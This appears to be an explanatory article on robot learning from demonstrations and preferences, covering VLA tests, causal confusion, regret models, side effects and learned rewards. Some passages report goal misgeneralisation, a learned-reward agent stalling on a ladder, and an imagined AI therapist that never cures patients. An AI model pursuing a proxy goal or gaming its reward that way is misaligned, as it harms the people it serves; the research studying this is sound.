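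Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm, using two tasks: stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With activations from the block task, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 attempts, although the instruction was about the toy. With activations from the toy task and an instruction about the blocks, it reached for the toy in 18 of 26 attempts. Without activations from the other task, it never did the wrong task in 49 attempts. The experimenters then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm closed its gripper at the recorded position, sometimes grasping nothing.

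These results are weaker evidence against VLAs than they may seem. The experimenters replaced activations in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network, where the activations are probably close to finished motor commands. Replaying motor commands would send any robot to the object's old position, however well it normally used its cameras. When the experimenters left the activations alone, the arm went to the object's new position. So the late layers of π0.5 seem to represent places rather than objects, but the policy could update the place when the object moved, at least on this table.

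### Changing the instruction

If a VLA has learned what the person wants, a new instruction should change what it does. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's "object" tasks. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

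In these tasks, a trained robot can work out what to do from the scene alone, so the instruction doesn't help it predict the demonstrated actions. The instruction matters more when the scene is ambiguous. Grant and colleagues found that with an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time on the object tasks but only 12% on the "goal" tasks, where the scene gives less indication of which job to do. Without an instruction, π0.5 fell from 91% to 32% on the object tasks and from 93% to 6% on the goal tasks. SmolVLA succeeded on 89% of its object attempts with an instruction and failed all 500 without one.

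The conclusion that VLAs ignore language is therefore too simple, but a model can use an instruction without understanding it. When the experimenters told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 97% of 30 attempts.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, published in October 2026, examined which words matter. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations, altered the instruction and measured how far the model's predictions then were from the demonstrated actions. To find out where in the network the instruction had its effect, they ran the model with the altered instruction but restored the activations of one layer, ℓ, from a run with the original instruction:

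effect of layer ℓ = error with layer ℓ restored − error without restoring it

A large difference means the layer carries information from the instruction to the actions. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" in place of "right". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. For GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about the same effect as replacing the object's name with a synonym.

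The findings are firmer for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi relied mostly on a faster approximation, whose results correlated with the direct measurements at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never let the robot act, so their results show that changing "left" to "right" alters the predicted movement, but not that the arm would go right.

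### A full carton of milk

A person who picks up a full carton of milk lifts it more slowly than an empty one. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested whether six VLAs adjust in the same way. In simulation, for example, a milk carton went from 32 to 309 grams without changing shape. With closed containers, the robot could tell the difference only from the instruction ("full carton of milk"). With mugs and bowls, the instruction stayed the same, but the robot could see the coffee or soup inside.

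To test whether the robots adapted, Xu compared the ten commands that each policy gave just after grasping the object:

R = average difference between attempts with the heavy and the original object / average difference between attempts with the same object

In most cases R was about 1, meaning that the commands for the heavy object differed from the original ones no more than they would if the robot repeated the same task. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full carton, but also when it mentioned an "empty carton". Two other models lifted faster when the contents were visible, the opposite of what people do.

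SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% with the full containers, and OpenVLA's fell from 81% to 49%. Rewording the instruction caused most of the drop. For every model, success fell at most 8 percentage points further with the extra weight than it did with the word "empty" and the original weight. π0.5 and a model called VLA-JEPA stayed within 5 points of their original success rates under all the reworded instructions. Their movements didn't adapt to the weight but usually worked anyway. With visible contents, π0.5's success rate fell from 90% to 77%.

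LIBERO gives every object the same density, so its demonstrations never include two milk cartons of the same size but different weights, one full and one empty. A policy fine-tuned on them has no example of a careful lift to copy. Xu suspects a similar gap in real data, because people who operate robots remotely can lift nearly everything the same way. A robot that plans towards a goal could in theory adjust its lift, but only if its world model included the weight of the milk.

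### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave an earlier explanation of why copied policies fail like this. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns to drive from video can predict most of the braking from the light alone, so training does little to make it detect pedestrians.

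Suppose a driver brakes for ten consecutive decisions out of every 100. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light is already on will be wrong only twice, when the braking starts and when it ends. It is 98% accurate on the recordings, but on a real road it will never start to brake. A policy that responds to the road ahead and gets 3% of decisions wrong scores worse on the recordings but drives far better.

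More recordings of the same kind don't solve this, because the light predicts braking in all of them. Hiding the dashboard makes the driver's actions harder to predict but can produce a better policy. De Haan and his co-authors found the same pattern in video games and simulated control tasks, where cloned policies did worse when their input included the previous action.

In LIBERO, an object's usual position has the same role as the light. The alphabet soup is always in about the same place, so a policy that reaches for that place fits the demonstrations as well as one that reaches for the soup. The two behave differently only when someone moves the soup. The identifiability problem from the previous section therefore affects policies as well as rewards.

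As a remedy, De Haan and his co-authors trained a policy that can ignore any chosen part of its input, then looked for the parts it should ignore. The robot could try the candidate policies and see which earned the most reward, or it could ask the expert what to do in states where the candidates disagreed. Both methods need more than the original recordings.

### Preferences about manner in a new layout

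The tests so far count whether the robot finished the job, but it can do so in a way the person dislikes. The benchmark *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) scores the two separately. It adds 37 preferences to LIBERO tasks. Some concern motion, such as moving slowly or keeping away from the stove. Others concern a particular skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle, or the choice of object, such as preferring red ones. The robot is given both the task and the preference in words, so it doesn't have to infer what the person wants.

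Each episode n gets a satisfaction score dₙ of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the robot also completes the task:

satisfaction = (1/N) Σ (1 if episode n succeeded, otherwise 0) × dₙ

Before any training on preferences, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks with motion preferences but scored only 24.4% on satisfaction, an average of ¼ per completed task. It did the tasks in much the same way whatever the person had asked for.

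Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of all three kinds of preference. In familiar layouts, overall satisfaction reached 82.5%, so a policy trained by imitation can learn to respect a stated preference. In new layouts with the same tasks and preferences, satisfaction fell to 28.4%. The comparison is a fair test of transfer because the model and its training were the same in both cases.

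However, most of the drop came from failed tasks. The robot completed 85.0% of tasks in familiar layouts and 37.5% in new ones. The ratio of satisfaction to success was 0.97 in familiar layouts and 0.76 in new ones. If it had stayed at 0.97, satisfaction in new layouts would have been about 36%. So roughly 46 points of the 54-point drop came from failed tasks, and 8 came from the robot following the preference less well in tasks it completed. This split is rough because the preference may also have been easier to follow in the tasks the robot completed.

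When the robot completed a task in a new layout, it nearly always followed preferences about skills, such as how to grip (0.94 per completed task), but it followed preferences about which object to choose much less often (0.61).

Another test checked whether the policy had learned each preference independently of the others. After training on preference A alone and on A and B together, it had to follow B alone. It completed 37.5% of these tasks and scored zero on satisfaction. The policy had apparently learned how to behave under "A and B" without learning what B contributed. In the reverse test, it trained on A and B separately and scored 25% when it had to combine them.

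With the total held at about 2,250 demonstrations, training on five layouts worked better than training on two. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks in the same layouts, but without the preference, also helped. This would be expected if causal confusion were the problem, because the added demonstrations let the robot see which parts of the movement belong to the preference and which to the task.

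Li and colleagues tested only simulated robots, and a motion planner produced most of the demonstrations from a few human examples. They also didn't test a reward-learning method on the same data, so the low score in new layouts doesn't show that inferring a reward would have worked better.

### Goals and rewards that fit by accident

A wrong goal can also fit the training scenes by accident. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps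 its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The agent had received the correct reward throughout its training, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. Its training involved no demonstrations, so the result applies most directly to robots that practise until they succeed, such as those trained with RECAP. But a program that inferred an explicit goal from recordings of the original levels would also have had no evidence to choose between these two goals.

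*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that was closer to learning from demonstrations. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner anyway, even though it was losing reward and could observe this. It had learned to follow the partner instead of working out the right order.

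Learned rewards have the same weakness. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop because liquids damage electronics. The robot may learn a reward for avoiding laptops, which is no help when someone carries a glass of water past a camera. Similarly, a robot that has seen someone pack a paintbrush for an art class may learn to value paintbrushes and then be unable to judge whether to pack modelling clay.

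Their method, also called GIFT, leaves the learned reward alone and changes how the robot describes a new scene:

1. The robot learns a reward from demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the demonstrations with trajectories that the person didn't choose, such as the shortest path. It then writes a sentence about the person's intent, for example "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".
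3. In a new scene, GPT-4o uses that sentence to match each new object to a training object with the same role, or marks it as irrelevant.
4. The robot scores a new trajectory τ′ as R(f(τ′)), where f replaces the new objects with their matches and R is the original reward.

The camera then counts as a laptop and the glass of water as a cup of coffee, so the old penalty applies to both.

In simulation, the robot had to predict which of two trajectories a person would prefer, in scenes with objects it had not seen in training. The four tasks used more than 50 objects in total. GIFT did better than the next best method on all four, by about 20% when packing a bag or filling a drawer and by about 7% when carrying a mug or sweeping up a spill. It also worked on a real robot arm in two of the tasks.

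One of the methods compared with GIFT also used GPT-4o to match objects, but without first inferring an intent. This comparison is fair because only the inferred intent differs. The other methods used older, narrower models to match objects by the similarity of their appearance or descriptions. GIFT's lead over those methods partly reflects what GPT-4o had learned about water and electronics in training.

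This knowledge helps when the person's reason is common. If the person in the coffee example went round the laptop to walk past the window, GPT-4o would probably still write something about liquids and electronics, and the robot would apply the wrong intent to many more objects. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT has no way to abstain when the inferred intent is uncertain. Their robot also received text descriptions of the objects, so it didn't have to recognise them from a camera image.

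### Comparing copying with the alternatives

Comparing GIFT's gains with π0.5's 28.4% doesn't show that rewards transfer better than actions, because the tasks differed. π0.5 had to find the object in a camera image, grasp it and carry it to the right place, while GIFT had to rank trajectories in a scene that someone had already described for it. Amin and colleagues didn't test a copied policy, and the LIBERO studies didn't test a method that infers goals or rewards.

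Fu and his co-authors came closer to a direct comparison when they disabled a four-legged robot's front legs and found that the learned reward did far better than the copied policy. But the robot with the learned reward could practise in its altered body, while the copied policy got no further training. Being able to guide new practice is a real advantage of having a reward, but it doesn't help a robot that has to get the coffee right on its first trip in a new office.

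Mehta and Losey gave cloning and reward learning the same demonstrations, and cloning performed better. Their learned reward outperformed cloning only when it also used corrections and comparisons, which cloning can't use as directly.

Methods that infer rules have had easier tests. Watanabe and colleagues' underwater robot coped when the fish moved, but it already had a list of the events that mattered, and its rule didn't include the fish's positions. A VLA given the soup's new position as a number, instead of having to find it in an image, might also do much better than the ones tested in LIBERO-PRO.

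## Do people care how a task is done, or only about the result?

A robot that finds the soup in a new kitchen may still bring it over in a way the person dislikes. The benchmark LIBERO-PeRM assumes that people have such dislikes and describes them to the robot in words, but a designer also needs to know how common they are and why people have them. Psychologists have studied what children copy from adults, and roboticists have asked adults to judge what robots do.

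### What children copy

In the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 study *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with each of five toys. With a small dumbbell, for example, the adult tried to pull it apart, but their hands slipped off the ends. When the children were given the toys, they completed about four of the five actions, as many as children who had seen the adult succeed and far more than children who had seen neither. When a mechanical device made the same slipping movements on the dumbbell, only about 10% of the children pulled it apart, compared with 60% after watching a person.

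Toddlers therefore seem to copy what the adult was trying to do. In 1999, Bellagamba and Tomasello found the same in 18-month-olds but not in 12-month-olds. Huang, Heyes and Charman suggested in 2002 that some of the children may have been responding to the toys themselves instead of the adult's intention. In their experiments, 19-month-olds also produced many of the actions after only seeing the relevant parts of the toys close together, without watching a failed attempt.

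*Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) tested whether infants also consider why someone used an odd method. An adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some 14-month-olds saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the first group used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of the second. The experimenters thought the infants had reasoned that someone with free hands must have had a reason to use her head. Baker and colleagues' goal inference follows the same logic, since a detour around a wall is informative about an agent's goal only if the agent could have gone through a gap instead.

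This result is more disputed. Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants need their hands for support when they lean forward, so they copy the head touch when the adult's hands are on the table and the movement matches one they can make. Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the blanket distracted the infants, and they reversed the pattern by changing how noticeable the surroundings were.

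Older children copy steps that plainly do nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect, then used it in a lower hole to get the reward. Both species copied both steps when the box was opaque. When it was transparent and the first step was visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but the children still copied it. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil trained children aged three to five to point out unnecessary actions and praised them for it. Many still copied such actions afterward, even when the experimenters had told them to do only what was needed.

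Lyons and his co-authors concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an object as part of how the object works. Others think children are learning a social rule. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy reported in 2013 that children protested when a puppet left out a useless step, especially if the adult had introduced the whole sequence as a named activity rather than a way of getting a result. How much children copy useless steps also varies between societies. Nielsen and Tomaselli reported such copying among Kalahari children in 2010, but Berl and Hewlett reported much less of it among Aka children in the Congo Basin in 2015.

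All of this evidence is about learners, so it can't show that demonstrators want their useless steps copied. The adult at the box poked the top hole because the experiment called for it, not out of any preference. At most, the children's behaviour suggests that humans have no single rule for what to copy. How much of a method they copy depends on their age, the apparent reason for the method and whether the adult seems to be teaching. People who are teaching do move differently from people who are just doing the job.

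### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

To find out what adults want, researchers often use comparison questions about two short clips of behaviour, called *segments*. They usually interpret the answers with the Boltzmann formula, applied to *partial returns*, the sums of the rewards within each segment:

P(person prefers σ₁ to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σ r in σ₂ − Σ r in σ₁))

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, gives a simple example where partial return, the sum of rewards in a segment of behaviour, fails to predict preferences. A robot has to reach a goal, and every step has a reward of −1. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose between them at random, but nearly everyone would prefer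 the first.

Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, which here means how much the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = V*(s₀) − (Σ r + V*(s_T))

V*(s) is the return from state s if the robot acts optimally from then on. If the robot starts five squares from the goal, V*(s₀) is −5. After two steps towards the goal it needs three more, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it needs seven more, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting regret into the same formula, with lower regret preferred, gives a 98% chance that the person chooses the first segment.

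When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret does not count good or bad luck. It is the sum of −A*(s, a) over the segment, where the *optimal advantage* A* is the value of an action minus the value of the best available action. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. By this measure, someone who spends their savings on lottery tickets has made a bad decision even if they win.

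Suppose a person watching the robot carry coffee cares only about speed and spills. Each step has a reward of −1 and a spill has a reward of −100, and one trip in twenty over the laptop ends in a spill. The person watches two clips. In one, the robot carries the cup over the laptop in four steps without spilling, and in the other it goes around the laptop in six. If the person judges by partial return, the direct trip is better by 2, and they should choose it 88% of the time. But the risk of a spill lowers the direct route's expected return to −9, compared with −6 for the detour, so the direct route has a regret of 3. A person who judges by regret therefore chooses the detour 95% of the time. A robot that interpreted that choice as a comparison of partial returns would wrongly conclude that the person disliked the route itself rather than the risk of a spill.

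To see which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per move. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the experimenters had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

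The regret model predicted the answers slightly better, with an average error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to each answer) of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means it gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, while partial return gave it about 54%. With small sets of answers, rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With large sets, both models did well, but the experimenters had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random movement.

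The participants had learned what everything in the game was worth, so the experiment shows how people compare behaviour when they already know the goal, but it cannot show whether they care how a task is done in their own kitchens.

### When the robot treats an advantage as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by partial return. The robot fits a score to each step so that the summed scores explain people's choices. Because those choices actually reflect sums of advantages, the robot learns the advantages and then uses them as rewards.

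If the robot learned the advantages perfectly, using them as rewards would do no harm in the same environment. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the robot gets the highest possible total, 0, from any state by always taking the best action. The advantage is the true reward shaped with V* as the potential. Like the button reward, though, it may be wrong once the wiring changes.

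Imperfect learning causes trouble even if nothing changes. In the example with a reward of −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, standing still has −1 and a step away has −2. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine the zero point, because adding the same number to every step leaves the differences unchanged. The robot might therefore learn 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which fit the answers equally well. If these numbers are used as rewards, the robot can earn 0.5 per step indefinitely by standing still, so it has no reason to reach the goal.

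Knox and colleagues found that the effect of this kind of error depends on the total score of each loop, meaning a path that returns to its starting state. If any loop has a positive total, the robot will avoid finishing. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish as soon as it can, even where it should carry on. In 1,080 runs on small grids, they compared treating the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, whether the highest loop total was positive or negative predicted which method would do better.

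Adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero, gives the scores a fixed point, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A robot can avoid the problem altogether by taking the highest-scoring action, since 1.5 is still the largest of the three numbers. But it is then using the scores as a policy, which is open to the same objection as cloning.

### Goals mixed with beliefs about what comes next

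The regret model also assumes that the person knows what the best behaviour is. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that has to reach some treasure quickly. One segment takes a single step to the left edge, and another takes two steps towards the treasure by the ordinary route. Two people who both want the robot to reach the treasure can prefer different segments. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second, while someone who thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may well prefer the first.

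If the grid doesn't wrap round, a robot that assumes everyone knows this will infer from the second person's choice that they place a high value on the left edge, so the robot will go there.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the robot instead score each segment by its *bootstrapped return*:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the treasure is four steps away after the two-step segment, so that segment is worth −6. The person who believes in wrapping thinks the left edge is two steps from the treasure, which makes the other segment worth −3. The person who doesn't thinks it is eight steps away, which makes the segment worth −9. The robot learns r and V separately from many such choices. It then keeps r, the goal, and can replace V with its own better predictions.

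If the person's estimates are correct, this model makes the same predictions as the first regret formula for two segments that start in the same state. The two models differ when the person is mistaken, which is when a more knowledgeable robot would be most useful. A chess player may always prefer clips in which their side captures the queen, but only because they expect the capture to help them win.

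The experiments used two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered the same reward from each person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than anyone would answer. The program learned faster when the two segments in a comparison ended in the same state, because the estimates of what would follow cancelled out.

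To learn which route a person prefers, a robot could show them two complete trips that both end with the cup on the desk. The person's beliefs about the rest of the trip would then not affect their choice, though their beliefs about the risk of a spill on the way still would. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, none of the three models, including their own, is sure to recover the right reward. They had no human participants, so how often people choose this way is an open question.

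### How people want household jobs done

In some studies, people watch a robot do a task and adjust its motion until it suits them. Hertel, Nguyen, Cabrera and a colleague at the University of Massachusetts Lowell ran two such studies, one with 10 people and one with 20. Participants demonstrated a task to a robot arm, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. They then explored different versions of the motion through a graphical interface while the robot estimated what they liked. The robot tried to reuse that estimate for the next task, such as closing the dishwasher.

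Preferences were difficult to reuse because they differed from person to person and from task to task, most clearly in how smooth the motion should be, according to the press notice for ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (2026). People also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. A policy that copied their demonstrations perfectly would therefore copy jerkiness they didn't want, and an IRL program that assumed the demonstrations were nearly optimal could wrongly infer that they liked it. The preference for smoother motion is consistent with the earlier finding that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do.

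The notice describes preferences as highly individual, but the paper's abstract also mentions some common trends, including a general wish for smooth motion. The study used 20 people, short tasks and one kind of robot arm, which isn't enough to show how far a sensible default would satisfy people. Hertel and colleagues also chose which qualities the motions traded off, so participants were in effect choosing from a list, as in the Delft study.

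Some people can't demonstrate what they want, like the teacher who can't reach the far side of a table. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) studied this problem with three manipulation tasks designed with assistive robots in mind. For example, if someone steering an arm with a joystick holds a cup within ten degrees of level, a robot that assumes they could have demonstrated anything will infer that they wanted it slightly tilted. A robot that compares the demonstration with simpler and clumsier ones, in which the cup tilts further, will infer that they were aiming for level. In the user study, the second kind of robot, which deliberately underestimated people's abilities, came closer to what they wanted than the first kind, which learned to reproduce what they had done.

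In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe that people receiving physical assistance often agree on the final goal but differ over how to reach it. One person may want a robot to hand them an object as fast as possible, while another wants it to be cautious. They cite earlier work in which robots that adapted to such preferences made collaborative assembly more efficient, so how a task is done can affect the result as well as the person's comfort. They also argue that people care how a robot learns from them. As the robot's estimate of a person's preferences improves, the most informative question may be a choice between movements that are all rather poor, which leaves the person thinking that the robot has made no progress.

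### Keeping control

People may also care who decides, regardless of how the robot moves. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine four versions of a household robot: one that was fully autonomous, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one that a professional operated remotely, and one that the user drove. Participants rated their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, for each version on a scale from 1 to 5.

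In a statistical model of the ratings, the user-driven robot scored 3.4, the one that learned from the user's demonstrations 2.5, and the fully autonomous one 1.5. The last two would both act without supervision, so most of the difference between them comes from who had taught them. An outside operator lowered the rating more than autonomy did, although the predicted rating was 2.6 for users who trusted the operator.

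How much control participants wanted depended on the task. They mostly favoured the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the post, and often ranked the user-driven one last or near last. But for preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

This pattern fits people who care only about results and take charge when a mistake would be serious. One participant wanted control "to ensure it does it right". The answers about playing a board game with a sick mother are harder to explain that way. A participant who preferred the robot that had learned from them wrote that "the important factor is which robot best represents me", and that the autonomous robot wouldn't represent them however well it played. This participant's own involvement in the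 game seems to be part of what they wanted to give the mother.

The participants were all between 18 and 34, mostly women, and from one university, and they rated descriptions of robots they had never used. No scenario specified that the robot would do the job correctly, so the survey can't separate a wish for control from a worry about mistakes. Someone who insists on making the allergic child's snack might let the robot do it after it had made a hundred safe ones, or might still want to do it themselves.

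## Which mistakes are more dangerous

Someone who won't let a robot make a snack for an allergic child is probably thinking less about how often robots make mistakes than about what a mistake could do to the child. A robot that has learned from the coffee trip can make several kinds of mistakes. If it has learned only that the coffee should reach the desk, it may carry the cup over the laptop. It may have learned to value a step along the way, such as standing at the coffee machine, for its own sake. Or it may repeat the person's movements in a room where they now do damage.

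A robot that carries coffee by the short route over the laptop saves two steps every morning. If one trip in twenty ends in a spill, it has a 95% chance of soaking the laptop within 60 mornings. Its goal penalizes only the lost coffee, not the damage to the laptop. Researchers call a change to the world that was not part of the intended goal a *side effect*. A robot that clears away a cup without its owner's consent makes a similar error, even if it breaks nothing.

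### What an undamaged room shows

A designer could list everything the robot mustn't damage, but the list would be very long, and people rarely think to mention things like a laptop. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the state of the room as evidence of what people want. People have been living in the room, so it is already more or less how they want it. In the paper's example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact, and Alice might well have broken it by now if she didn't care about vases, so the robot should go round it.

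The spill figures show how strong this evidence can be. If someone had carried coffee over the laptop on each of the last 60 mornings, it would have had only about a 5% chance of staying dry. If they had always gone round it, it would certainly be dry. A dry laptop is about 22 times as likely if the person goes round, and the robot can work this out without watching any trips. With only five mornings, the ratio is 1.3. A laptop locked in a drawer is no evidence, because it would be dry either way.

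Shah and his co-authors turned this idea into a form of maximum causal entropy IRL that needs no demonstration. Let s_T be the state in which the robot finds the room, and let θ be the weights in Alice's reward. The probability of finding the room like this is a sum over everything that could have happened beforehand:

P(s_T | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), for all trajectories τ that end in s_T

The program looks for the weights that make this probability as high as possible. For each possible past, it works out how it would adjust the weights if it had watched that past as a demonstration. It then averages the adjustments, counting the more probable pasts more heavily. Finally, it adds the inferred weights to the task that Alice set:

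θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_task

where λ sets how much the task counts.

Experiments in small grid worlds compared this method with a robot that pursued only the stated task and with two general penalties for side effects. One penalised any change from the room's starting state. The other, *relative reachability*, penalised actions that made states unreachable if they would have stayed reachable had the robot done nothing.

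When a vase stood in the way, only the robot that considered nothing but its task broke it. The methods differed more when the right behaviour involved some change. In a room with a toy train running round a track, the robot penalised for departures from the starting state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In another grid, two apples lay in a basket near some apple trees, and only the robot using the new method inferred that Alice wanted apples picked. In a third, one battery was missing and the train was running, and the robot using the new method inferred that it should put the next battery in the train, even when its instructions mentioned only the door. Under both penalties, using the battery this way counted as a side effect to avoid.

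The new method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken but directly on the robot's own route. The intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked through it, while both general penalties protected it. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it had to consider routes on which she would have met the vase. This failure is worrying for real robots, because a long mechanical arm may reach over shelves that nobody has ever reached over.

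The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting in the room. If it assumes too short a time, it remains unsure about everything. If it assumes too long a time, it still infers correctly what to avoid but underestimates how much she wants apples, because picking only two in a hundred steps suggests she doesn't want them much.

Shah and colleagues also gave the program hand-written features and a complete model of how each grid worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to simulated robots with continuous movements, where a program can't list every possible past. The program learns to simulate backwards from the present, guessing the last action and the state before it. It then simulates forwards under the reward it has inferred so far. If the vase survives in the backward runs but breaks in the forward ones, the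 program lowers the reward for broken vases.

In some cases, the program could reproduce a skill from a single state, such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg. But that state included the speed of every joint, and a robot couldn't learn that much by looking around an office. Lindner and colleagues also point out that if someone is too busy to clean their room, the mess doesn't show how clean they would like it to be.

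*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks (2020)* does not rely on past behaviour and instead adds a reward for what the robot could still achieve if someone gave it a different task afterwards. Breaking a vase lowers that reward because the robot can no longer put flowers in it. A simpler bonus for keeping everything reversible stops working when the task itself is irreversible. A robot making an omelette loses the bonus when it breaks the eggs, and then has no reason to protect the vase. The reward for future tasks needs a comparison with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Otherwise, the robot may interfere with other people, for example by stopping someone from eating the last biscuit so that it can still serve the biscuit later.

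### Means treated as ends

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer their taste, or may dislike vegetables and eat them to stay healthy. In the first case a helpful assistant would cook more vegetables, and in the second it would look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to introduce an error in which the assistant values something for its own sake when the person valued it only for what it led to.

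This error can do harm, because a robot that likes every step of a job may still fail to do the job. They show this with a three-state environment, which a coffee robot can illustrate. The robot waits in the hall (reward 0 per step) until someone wants coffee, which takes 100 steps on average. It then goes to the machine (reward −1), delivers the coffee (reward 20), and returns to the hall. A full round takes about 102 steps and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. The robot can also stay at the machine, for a reward of −1 per step.

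Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives +1 for being at the machine. Under that reward, staying there earns 1 per step and doing the job earns about 0.21, so the robot never leaves the machine. Its average true reward is then −1, the worst possible. Any learned reward above 0.2 for being at the machine has the same effect, and 0.2 is only a hundredth of the reward for a delivery.

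Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of two things. Apart from its scale and an added constant, the learned reward is

r̂(s) = (1 − κ) r(s) + κ V(s)

Here r is the true reward and V(s) is the value of state s, meaning how much more reward than the average the robot can expect from there on. κ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the robot has confused the two. In the coffee example, a κ of about 0.06 is enough to keep the robot at the machine. In the three-state environment, any fixed κ above zero provably leads to the worst possible average reward if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

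Reward shaping gives the robot an early reward and subtracts it when the robot moves on. With this error, the robot keeps the early reward and receives it again at every step.

They expect the error to be serious in environments where the robot can't often revisit the states with high reward, but can often revisit some state that has a high value and a reward well below average. For example, a robot can't deliver coffee often, because people don't want a cup every minute, but it can often return to the coffee machine, which has a high value and a low reward.

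Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent with a learned reward played *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Treatment starts with short periods of not washing and builds up to longer ones. If the therapist has learned a reward for the short periods themselves, it may never move on to longer ones, because a cured patient would stop coming.

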